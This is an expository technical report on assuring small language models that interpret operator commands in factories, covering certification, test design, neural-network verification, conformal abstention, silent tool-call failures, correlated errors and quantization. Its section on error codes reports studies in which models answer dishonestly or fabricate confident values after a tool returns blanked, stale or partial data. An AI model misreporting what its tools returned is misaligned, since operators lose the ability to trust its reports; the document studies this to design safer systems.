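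TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* certificate covers defined uses and requires an audit every year and a new certification after three years. The company currently certifies only models trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer. A language model trained further on labelled operator requests would arguably qualify, but one that was only given a list of actions in its prompt probably would not.

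Another certification company, exida (2025), wants developers to confirm that the training data cover the entire operating domain and that the model operates only in situations that match those data. This is hard to do for a language model, because makers of small models seldom publish all their training data.

TR 5469 leaves room for assuring the model itself in its class II, which covers AI that needs methods beyond the existing standards. According to BSI, the TS 22440 series that will follow it is meant to apply to all types of AI technology.

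The certificates issued so far cover less than the argument calls for. In August, TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles. The certificate covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. An auditor can evidently assess how a company develops AI, but such a certificate provides little information about how often a particular model is wrong.

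### A tested version that stays the same

A model that keeps learning in service gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains. Freezing the weights prevents this, but the output also depends on the quantization, the prompt, the list of actions, the software that runs the model and the rule for picking a token, so engineers have to fix those too. The simplest rule is to always pick the highest-scoring token. A checksum, a short number that changes if any bit of a file changes, lets the computer detect the wrong version and refuse to start.

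Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, as the trade magazine Electronics World points out, so the tests should run on the same hardware as the product.

Freezing the model also preserves its mistakes. If it turns "ease off oven 2" into a request to slow the conveyor, it will do so every time. Engineers can at least reproduce the mistake and check whether a correction worked.

### Operating conditions and test data

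A test result means little without a description of the cases it represents. Schweighofer and colleagues ask for this description to cover how the inputs arise, which technical conditions they must meet, and how to draw a random sample of them. For the paint shop, the inputs might be requests about ovens 1 to 3 and the current recipes, typed in German or English by trained operators at the line's panel. The sample might be every twentieth request from all shifts over three months.

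The sampling method can change what a score means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, the system can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If half the sample is red, 80% accuracy means the system judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly. The paint shop has the same problem with rare but important requests, such as those about a jammed conveyor.

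The test data must also be independent of the training data. A well-known system for detecting pneumonia did well partly because X-rays of the same patients were in both sets, and its performance dropped after its developers put each patient's X-rays in only one set. Operators have their own stock phrases, so engineers should also keep each operator's requests in a single set. The test set must be large enough too. If a model answers 94 out of 100 requests correctly, that is not sufficient evidence, at the usual 5% significance level, that its accuracy exceeds 90%.

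TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors often find that developers have skipped such steps. Some had trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries but planned to use it across Europe. Others had simulated certain operating conditions with image filters without ever recording the real ones.

### Arguments that connect the evidence

An assurance case uses this evidence to argue that a system is safe for a stated use. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a well-known method for building such a case for machine learning. Its six stages are defining the model's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for that part.

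The first stage matters most for a factory. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, repeats the AMLAS principle that safety arguments make sense only in the context of the whole system. Suppose the model wrongly chooses "restart conveyor" while someone is clearing a jam. If a guard switch blocks the restart, the mistake only delays work by a few seconds. Without the switch, the conveyor can crush the person's hand, and the engineers might require that the model make this mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 requests. They then have to show that the data include requests made during jams, that the tests support the figure and that the panel runs the tested version.

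Laying out the argument helps a reviewer notice, for example, that all the test requests came from the day shift. It doesn't strengthen the evidence, and showing that a model meets a requirement of one in 10,000 is much harder than writing the requirement.

### Proofs about neural networks

Tests cover only the requests that someone tried. Formal verification aims to prove a property for every input in a defined region.

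Many tools do this by calculating ranges. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2*x* − *y*), where *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The tool carries such ranges through the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for one action is still above the highest possible score for every other, the network chooses that action throughout the region.

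The ranges tend to become too wide. If two neurons both output *x* and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the ranges alone give −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools track how each value depends on the inputs, and split the region into smaller ones when the result is inconclusive. The number of regions can grow very quickly.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main group, 1,982 by proving the property and 1,182 by finding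 an input that broke it. These four sets show the range:

| Network | Parameters | Input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 numbers | Limits on the advice for given ranges of flight data |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 numbers | Same class throughout a region |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 pixel values | Same class if each value changes by at most 1/255 |
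| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 pixel values | Same class after changes to one, several or all values |

The largest of these networks has more parameters than some small language models, but its 18 verification problems cover only slightly altered copies of particular images. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify, so the proposed vision transformers were made shallow and narrow, and one of their standard components was replaced.

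Proofs work best on networks that receive a few physical quantities, such as the one for aircraft or a small classifier inside a PLC that receives five sensor readings. An engineer can state exactly what the classifier should do when, say, the temperature is above 230 degrees and rising.

The sentence classifier is the closest example to the paint shop, but its verification leaves gaps. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate variations of a sentence, convert them all and draw the smallest box that contains the results. They then use the verification tool to try to prove that the 4,000-parameter classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. The box may also exclude new phrasings of the sentence or include sentences with a different meaning.

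Work on complete language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops certificates for networks the size of BERT-tiny (about 4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (about 124 million), but each certificate applies only to a limited neighbourhood around an input. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies parts of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). Its overall error bound relies on measurements with test prompts and on an unproved assumption about how strongly each part reacts to small changes. The paper explicitly makes no formal guarantee for all inputs.

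Testing every input is not feasible either. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of only 500 words, there are about 31 trillion five-word requests, and a computer that checked 1,000 a second would need almost 1,000 years. Exhaustive testing becomes feasible if the input is restricted to a fixed structure. If every request consists of one of five verbs, one of three ovens and a whole-number temperature from 120 to 200, there are 1,215 possible requests, and a computer can test them all in an afternoon.

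Proofs have other drawbacks. Training a network to be easy to verify reduces its accuracy, and some of its correct answers still can't be proved robust. One image classifier in the competition was right on 83.5% of test images, but the tool could prove for only 66.0% that tiny changes to the image wouldn't change the answer. The tools also make mistakes. In 2026, one of them returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, although the winner had only one.

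The main limitation is that most of these properties concern consistency rather than correctness. A model can be proven to give the same answer to slightly different requests and still give the wrong answer. Correctness can't be proven in the same way because nobody has formally defined what an operator means by a request like "take it down a bit".

### Abstention with a calculated threshold

Even without a proof, software can stop a model from acting on doubtful requests. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for identifying those requests.

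For the paint shop, operators first mark the correct action for 1,000 requests not used in training. The software reads the model's scores for the letters A to L and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical questions, also uses a language model's scores for a closed list of answers. The software then calculates a nonconformity score for each request, which is one minus the probability of the correct action. A score of 0.03 means the model gave the correct action a probability of 0.97, while a score of 0.90 means it gave most of the probability to other actions.

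The engineers sort the 1,000 scores from lowest to highest. To keep the correct action on the list with probability 1 − α, they take the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of examples and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99% coverage, 1,001 × 0.99 is 990.99, so they take the 991st score. If that score is 0.80, the software from then on keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.20.

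| Request | Most probable actions | Actions kept | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower oven 2 by ten" | Lower oven 2: 0.97 | 1 | Carries it out |
| "Turn it down a bit" | Lower oven 2: 0.52; slow conveyor: 0.31 | 2 | Asks which one |
| "Something smells odd" | Call maintenance: 0.17 | 0 | Calls a person |

This way of responding follows *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024), in which a chatbot acts if one possible intention remains and asks a clarifying question if a few remain. If too many remain, it asks the user to rephrase or hands over to a person. An empty list means the input is too unusual to classify, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

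If a new request comes from the same source as the 1,000 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. In at least 991 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the correct action stays on the list with a probability of at least 991/1,001, or just over 99%. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces longer lists, and a useless one includes nearly all 12 actions.

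However, the 99% is an average over all requests. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 requests come while the conveyor is jammed. If the software drops the correct action ten times in 1,000 requests, and all ten are during jams, coverage is still 99% overall but only 75% during jams. Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for jams because the PLC can detect them, but 99% coverage requires at least 99 examples from jams. With only 40, the threshold would be the 41st of 40 scores, which does not exist, so the software would have to keep all 12 actions for every request during a jam.

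Even with 99% coverage, more than 1% of executed actions can be wrong. If only 200 of 1,000 requests leave a single action to execute and all ten misses are among them, 5% of the executed actions are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore favors measuring how likely an answer is to be correct when the model gives one. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control the error rate among accepted answers directly. A plant should ask its vendor whether a guarantee refers to coverage or to the accuracy of executed actions.

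A change in the plant voids the guarantee. If the company adds a fourth oven or renames its recipes, new requests no longer come from the same source as the 1,000 examples, but the software keeps using 0.80 and raises no alarm. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, if the mix of requests shifts but the right answers stay the same, the error rate can rise by no more than the statistical distance between the old mix and the new one. For example, if 5% of requests are of a kind that never occurred before, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 6%. This limit does not apply if the right answers change.

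The method also assumes that one of the 12 actions is correct. If an operator asks for something else, the model may still give one of the 12 a probability of 0.95, and the software will carry out that action. Engineers can add "none of these" as a thirteenth choice, but they then need examples of the many different requests that belong in that category.

### Whether narrowing removes failures or hides them

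Making the model choose from a closed list eliminates some failures, such as invented variables and pressure limits. It also makes response time vary much less, because the model generates only one token.

A narrow model that chooses from a list of 12 actions can still choose the wrong one, and its mistakes are harder to notice than a chatbot's. A chatbot that misunderstands a question about a jam may write a paragraph about the wrong machine, which the operator sees at once. The narrow model outputs the letter G, which looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The list also doesn't limit what people can type.

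If a model can choose from only 12 actions, there are 132 ways to confuse one with another, and an engineer can review them all in a day. Most will waste time or energy, and a few may be dangerous. If all the dangerous ones involve "restart conveyor", the engineer can remove that action from the list and leave it to a physical button. This makes the system safer without any evidence about the model, so some of a narrow model's safety comes from the limits on what it can do.

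### Twelve buttons instead

A task that is narrow enough to assure may no longer need a language model. Typical findings of TÜV AUSTRIA's audits include tasks that a simple rule-based system could have solved, and deep neural networks whose developers could not explain why a simpler method would not be enough.

| Design | Requests it can handle | Evidence that engineers can get |
|---|---|---|
| Menu with 12 buttons | Those on the labels | A test of every button |
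| Fixed sentence pattern | 1,215 sentences | A test of every sentence |
| Small trained classifier | New phrasings similar to the training data | Test results, a conformal threshold, a fixed running time and perhaps some proofs |
| Frozen language model with 12 outputs | A wider range of phrasings and languages | Test results and a conformal threshold |

For most routine settings, the menu is the better choice. Operators can press the wrong button, but no software has to infer what they meant. Where they need to use their own words, a classifier is a serious alternative. den Hengst and colleagues tested their method mainly with BERT, a language model from 2018 that they had trained further as a classifier, and one of their data sets has 12 intentions. The usual version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, which is at the bottom of the small range. As a classifier, it gives one score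 per action and generates no text.

A generative model has an advantage when operators speak many languages, describe problems at length or need new actions every few weeks. It can start from a prompt, without the labelled examples a classifier needs. But a plant that wants assurance has to label requests anyway, 1,000 for the threshold alone and more for an independent test. The plant could label another batch to train a classifier, run both models on the same test requests, and keep the language model only if it makes clearly fewer serious mistakes.

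## How a language model's failures differ from software bugs

Anyone choosing between a language model, a classifier and a row of buttons for a plant needs to know what kinds of mistake the model makes, as well as how many. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) recorded such mistakes individually. They connected five language models to a Siemens S7-1500 controller through OPC UA and gave each model the same 50 written commands to change the machine's settings.

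### Fifty commands to one controller

The controller held four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Each model could call one tool to read a variable, another to write a new value, and a third to adjust the current value by an amount or a percentage. The third tool did the arithmetic, so the model only had to supply the right variable and amount. The researchers logged all four variables after every command and counted a command as correct only if every change was right.

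GPT-5 mini got 49 of the 50 commands right (98%), and GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 each (96%), but fifty commands are too few to tell 96% from 98%. Two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b, got 45 each (90%). They have roughly 20 and 32 billion parameters, above the small range, and ran on a workstation with two NVIDIA L40S graphics cards. The researchers then moved the design to a machine that spray-coats bundles of wire, where they ran an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at 16 bits on one L40S. They give no accuracy figure for that model.

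The 15 failed commands contained 16 errors. Nine were sign errors, mostly missing minus signs. In three cases, a model carried out an action twice, probably because it misinterpreted the result of its first call. Two errors came from misreading a verb and one from using the wrong tool. In the remaining case, GPT-5 mini asked the user to confirm its interpretation, which was scored as a failure although it was the safest of the 16 outcomes.

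The table gives an example of each type that changed the speed of a motor running at 100 before the command. Each command also changed a second setting, which the table leaves out.

| Error | Command | Correct speed | Actual speed | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing minus sign | "Reduce speed by 10" | 90 | 110 | Compare the verb with the sign of the change |
| Action carried out twice | "Increase speed by 20" | 120 | 140 | Block a second change to the same variable |
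| "Drop" read as "set" | "Drop motorspeed 5" | 95 | 5 | Limit the size of a change |
| Wrong tool | "Adjust motorspeed to 30" | 30 | 130 | Compare the new value with the number in the command |

These checks can conflict. A gate that allows changes of at most 30 blocks the fall to 5, but it accepts the wrong rise to 130 and would have refused the correct change to 30. A program that could work out the right speed from any sentence would catch all four errors, but it would also make the model unnecessary.

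### The path of a missing minus sign

GPT-5 made the first error in the table on the 26th command. It chose the right tool and variable but supplied 10 instead of −10.

Suppose the plant has several ordinary checks. The type check accepts 110 because it is a number, and the range check accepts it because it allows speeds from 0 to 150. A watchdog timer, which stops a machine if a program fails to report in time, does not trip because the command arrived promptly and the PLC never stopped scanning. The OPC UA server returns a success code because it stored the value. If the software then reads the variable back to check it, it gets 110, the value the tool wrote.

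This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that raises no error or alarm because it is well formed, plausible and within range. Every check worked as designed, but none compared the action with the request.

A short program could do that for simple commands by looking for words such as "reduce", "lower" and "drop" and rejecting any resulting increase. It would miss "take it down a bit". A confirmation screen could read both speeds from the PLC and show the change from 100 to 110 next to the word "reduce", and an attentive operator would notice the mismatch. Engineers could also replace the adjusting tool with separate tools for increasing and decreasing, each accepting only positive numbers. The model could still choose the wrong tool, but it could no longer omit a minus sign. Whether 110 is dangerous depends on the state of the machine, which none of these measures checks.

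### What error codes reveal

*ToolScan*, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises in a review of agent failures, sorts mistakes in tool calls into seven types. Wrong function names, argument names or data types and broken formatting are easy to notice, because the receiving program normally can't process the call. Wrong values, repeated calls and missing calls are harder to notice because they usually don't cause an error.

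*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) gives an example of a noisy failure. The model Granite 4 Small completed a simple file task in 29 of 30 identical runs. In the other run, it left out a closing brace, received an error message and repeated the mistake until it had used up its attempts. The files were never created, and the cause was visible in the log.

In short question-and-answer tasks, wrong answers are far more common than other failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. Of 5,823 failed attempts, 95% were wrong answers. The others were refusals, answers that hit the length limit and a few technical errors.

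Error codes also matter when a sensor or database fails and the model has to deal with the result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up a value and then gave it an unusable reply. When the reply carried the status "error", the model reported the failure honestly every time. When the status was "ok" but the value had been blanked out, the model answered dishonestly 45% of the time, either stating a value anyway or giving a false reason for withholding it. When the status was "ok" but the data was outdated, it answered dishonestly 19% of the time.

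Incomplete data are especially risky. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into real files, databases and web requests. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for an industrial PC, ended 26% of the faulty runs with a confident wrong answer. Across all four models tested, 38% of runs ended this way when a tool returned only part of the data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750 dollars.

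A gateway that passes on only half a shift's temperatures with a success code can lead a model to make the same mistake. The gateway should mark missing or old readings as errors, because models handle reported failures much better than ones they have to infer.

### Repeatability and wording

Engineers usually track down a bug by reproducing it. In a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every version on a million test cases. One version used `y[i]` where it needed `y[j]`, and failed 1,297 of the tests. Another had a bug that was harder to pin down because one of its functions sometimes returned whatever happened to be in memory, giving acceptable results on some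 calls and not on others.

A language model may not repeat its mistakes, even with frozen weights and software that always picks the highest-scoring token, because details outside the model can change the output. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, ran one seven-billion-parameter model this way through two software libraries and got identical text in only 206 of 260 cases. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, sent each prompt to hosted models twice because answers can change between identical calls even with the randomness setting at zero. Quantization and memory faults can add further errors.

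Wording has a larger effect in the best models. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four versions that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if they answered all four versions correctly four times in a row.

The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4% when it had to pass all 16 attempts. Almost all of the drop came from the different versions rather than repetition, since the model answered 97.5% of individual questions correctly four times in a row. If each attempt had failed independently at the single-try rate, the model would have passed all 16 only about 70% of the time. Its failures therefore cluster on particular inputs, as ordinary bugs do, but nobody can tell which inputs.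 Each of the 12 best models failed on just one of the four versions in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all, and failure on one version was only a weak sign of failure on the others.

These percentages don't carry over directly to a factory. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and more than half of them involve images. The leading models are also far larger than anything that runs on an operator panel, and the gap was much wider for weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 69% to 19%. A plant that tests a small local model should write each request in several ways and count it as passed only if the model handles every version.

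### Finding the cause and repairing it

Knight and Leveson found and corrected all 45 faults in their students' programs. A programmer can change `y[i]` to `y[j]` with one keystroke and trace which other results depend on that line. GPT-5 turned "Reduce speed by 10" into an increase by omitting a minus sign, and it has no line of code where a programmer could add the sign. It had carried out "Drop motorspeed 5" correctly two commands earlier, so it had not simply failed to learn what a reduction is.

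The model's written reasoning may not show the cause of a failure either. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model, usually one of the smallest, made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

Engineers can still repair the behaviour without finding its cause, by changing the prompt, training the model further or changing the tools around it. But a new prompt or new weights could alter any other answer, including ones that were right. How often this happens varies. In one test, Sethi and colleagues added a sentence that made the model state, before answering, whether its lookup had succeeded. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, and of 688 test items, 92 improved and one got worse.

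*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found a less consistent effect. Models that were warned about a bad value still gave a wrong answer in 70% of cases. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18%, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When ordinary software withheld the bad value, 1.7% of answers were wrong, and no model's rate exceeded 4%. The software does this by preventing an answer, so somebody still has to find the right value.

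Fixing ordinary software can break things too, but engineers can often tell which parts of a program to retest. They can't do that with a model, so it is better to fix the problem in the tools where possible.

### Invented causes and missing warnings

An assistant that only explains faults can also fail silently. If an oven's temperature reading jumps, the oven may be hotter, the thermometer may be faulty, or something may have corrupted the number on its way to the screen. Klymenko tested whether four local models with 3 to 32 billion parameters could tell these causes apart in 260 simulated incidents involving a tank and a heated vessel.

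Conventional detectors were right in 90% of the incidents, while the models were right in 5% to 41% when given only the raw readings. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, classified 258 of the 260 incidents as instrument faults, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model classified 259 that way. Both missed all 60 incidents in which the process had changed. At a real oven, that mistake could send a technician to look for a new thermometer while the temperature kept rising.

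The models did better when given the evidence the detectors had extracted, but they were still right in only 47% to 59% of incidents. The largest was no better than the smallest. Larger models also struggle with diagnosis. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test based on machine data, no model could reliably name the one setting that was wrong.

Klymenko recommends leaving the diagnosis to the detectors and using the model only to put it into words. An ordinary program then checks, among other things, that the text names the cause the detectors found and contains only numbers that appear in the data. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and Klymenko judged 46 of a sample of 50 to be faithful to the evidence. The design prevents the model from inventing a different cause, but a clear explanation doesn't show that the cause is right. The detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, and every explanation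 of those incidents that passed the checks repeated the mistake.

Omissions are harder to check than false statements. In the same experiment, Llama 3.2 quoted a measurement in only 14% of its explanations, compared with 65% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A typical Llama 3.2 explanation read: "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process." This explanation is true and passes every rule, but it contains nothing a technician could check.

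A missing warning is more serious. If an assistant explains how to clear a jammed conveyor but omits the step of locking the power switch in the off position, every sentence it produces may still be correct, and a program that checks each sentence against the manual will then find no error. To catch the omission, the program needs a list of the warnings required for each job. With that list, it can print the warnings itself in fixed wording, regardless of the model's output.

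### A frozen model in a plant that has changed

In the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, the models' only information about the machine was a fixed list in their prompt, which gave the name, OPC UA address and data type of each variable. Such a list can become wrong if the machine's variables change after an engineer writes it.

Suppose technicians later replace the motor's drive. The old drive took its speed in revolutions per minute, but the new one takes a percentage of its maximum speed, which is 1,500. The variable keeps its name, address and type. When an operator types "set speed to 40", the model writes 40, as it did in every test, but the motor now turns at 600 revolutions per minute. The range check still allows anything from 0 to 150, and the server again reports success. Tests run before the change could not have revealed this error, because 40 was then the correct output.

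An old operator panel would make the same mistake. Engineers can search the panel's software for every use of the variable and correct it, and they can correct the list in a prompt just as easily, but they can't search a model's weights this way. If the plant trained the model further on last year's requests, the old units and names may still appear in its answers after engineers correct the list.

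A simple safeguard is to give the PLC program a version number and have the command gate block all writes after that number changes until an engineer has reviewed the list, the limits and the tests. This doesn't cover changes outside the program, such as a new drive that uses the same variable as the old one, so the plant's maintenance procedure has to include the assistant.

### Why a second model is a weak check

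A second valve protects against the first one sticking, but a second language model would offer similar protection only if it made different mistakes from the first.

In the 50-command experiment, gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32b, which come from different companies, each failed five commands. If their failures had been unrelated, they would both have failed the same command about once in every two such experiments. In this experiment they both failed two of the same commands, and both made a sign error each time. A program that compared their outputs might well have treated the agreement as confirmation. Four of the five models failed the 48th command, if GPT-5 mini's question counts as a failure. If failures were unrelated and occurred at the observed rates, that would happen in roughly one experiment out of 500.

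Two shared commands are only weak evidence, but larger studies have also found that models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

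Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. The study examined 15 downloadable models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. These correlations would raise the 1% in the example to 4.2% and 3.3%, so choosing a different family would help a little. The relative benefit was smaller in the actual data, where pairs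 from the same family accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases and mixed pairs in 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

Adding more models doesn't remove the shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. Voting can't select a correct answer that no model gave. Asking one model several times has the same limit. If it answers a question correctly five times out of six, the majority of three attempts is right 93% of the time instead of 83%, but if it always answers incorrectly, voting doesn't help.

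Conventional software can fail this way too. Knight and Leveson's experiment tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and found that they don't. If the 27 programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. Some of the student programmers at both universities had made the same geometry mistakes.

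In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were unrelated. Many of the programs made the same error of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Voting could not correct a fault shared by two of the three programs, and the worst trios still failed 419 tests.

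A different kind of check should share fewer of the model's errors, but the result depends on whether the model or the check settles disagreements. Kim gave seven large language models data from a simulated chemical plant, along with the verdict of a conventional diagnostic program. The program alone was right in 83% of cases and the language models alone in 65%. Language models that could see the program's verdict reached 77%. Always choosing the correct diagnosis when either source had it would have given 93%. The models' main failure was keeping their own wrong diagnosis, which they did in 140 of the 295 cases where the program could have corrected them. A conventional check should therefore be able to block the model's action directly, rather than serve as evidence for the model to weigh.

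### Silent failures in ordinary software

A sceptical engineer could object that most of this is true of software in general, since conventional programs also produce plausible wrong results without an error code. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) describes a commercial search service that expects a range of company sizes in the form "51,200". If a client writes "51-200", the service ignores the range and returns 160,884 results instead of 28,417, with a success code.

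Industrial software has such bugs too. Klymenko corrected several in Eclipse Milo, an open-source OPC UA library. Some made the library convert or subtract very large whole numbers incorrectly, so a reading from a working sensor could change in transit.

The objection is right that conventional software can also fail silently. A plant that trusts a number because it arrived with a success code is taking a risk whether or not a language model produced it. But engineers can find out more about a software bug than about a language model's fault. The bugs in Milo affect certain data types in certain versions of the library, so a plant can check whether it uses them and install the correction to fix the problem. Nobody can give a similar description of the commands on which GPT-5 loses a minus sign. Testing can show that it handles a particular command correctly, but provides much less evidence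 about the next one.

This difference matters most when a model on a computer beside the PLC interprets new requests every day. When a model writes the PLC's program, its mistakes become ordinary bugs. The bug behind the wrong circle is in a particular function, appears for particular inputs and stays fixed once someone corrects it. A small classifier inside the PLC falls in between. It repeats its errors exactly and has a short list of possible outputs, but an engineer can't tell from its weights why it chose the wrong one.

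These experiments used test benches, benchmarks and simulations, so they can't show how often such failures have damaged equipment or injured people in working factories. Accident records may not show it either. In the case of the missing minus sign, an ordinary log would contain an authorised account, a valid speed and a successful write, and an investigator might reasonably conclude that the operator had asked for a higher speed. To distinguish a model's error from an operator's request, the plant has to record the operator's exact words, the model's tool call, the old and new values, and the versions of the model and prompt.

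## What compression and low-cost hardware do to a model's errors

A log entry that names the model only as "Qwen3 8B" doesn't show whether the model was compressed or what hardware and software it runs on. The vendor may have tested it on a server at 16 bits per parameter, while the plant runs a 4-bit copy on an industrial PC with a different chip, less memory and a different runtime (the software that runs the model). The two copies give the same answer to most requests, but how much of the vendor's test evidence still applies at the machine depends on the requests where they differ.

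### How rounding reverses a close choice

A model scores each candidate token by multiplying internal values by weights and adding the products. Suppose an operator has typed "Reduce speed by 10" and the next token should be a minus sign. In this simplified example, each score depends on only two internal values, 3 and 2, and the 4-bit format rounds every weight to the nearest tenth.

| Candidate token | Original weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score |
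|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign | 0.44 and 0.33 | 1.98 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Digit 1 | 0.36 and 0.41 | 1.90 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 2.0 |

The original model outputs −10, but the compressed one outputs 10 and the motor speeds up, even though no weight changed by more than 0.04. Rounding can shift either score by at most 0.25 here, so a lead of more than 0.5 could not have been reversed. A real model adds up thousands of products in each of dozens of layers. Many of the rounding errors cancel, but the rest can still reverse a close choice.

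Average accuracy can hide these reversals. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of quantizing models on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the 16-bit original, yet up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips roughly cancel because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered exam questions correctly, the average gap in probability between its first and second choices was 0.72. When it was wrong, the gap was 0.49. One 4-bit version changed 13% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. For example, compression might change 40 right answers and 100 wrong ones in a model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. If 40 of the changed wrong answers become right, the score is still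 500, but 80 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

Newer and smaller models behave the same way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On one set of questions, 4-bit Gemma 3 1B scored 0.6 points higher than the original, but 7.8% of its results changed. A list of mistakes compiled on the server may therefore not match the mistakes made on the device. If engineers removed "restart conveyor" from a model's options because the server copy confused it with other actions, the device copy may confuse something else.

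### Tool calls at 8, 4 and 2 bits

Tool calling holds up fairly well under moderate compression but deteriorates sharply under heavier compression. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) gave three Polish-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters the same tool tasks at six precisions. Going from 4 to 3 bits made no significant difference. Going from 3 to 2 bits cut the largest model's success rate from 71.6% to 4.5%, and the other two models' rates from 46.3% to 14.9% and from 22.4% to 1.5%.

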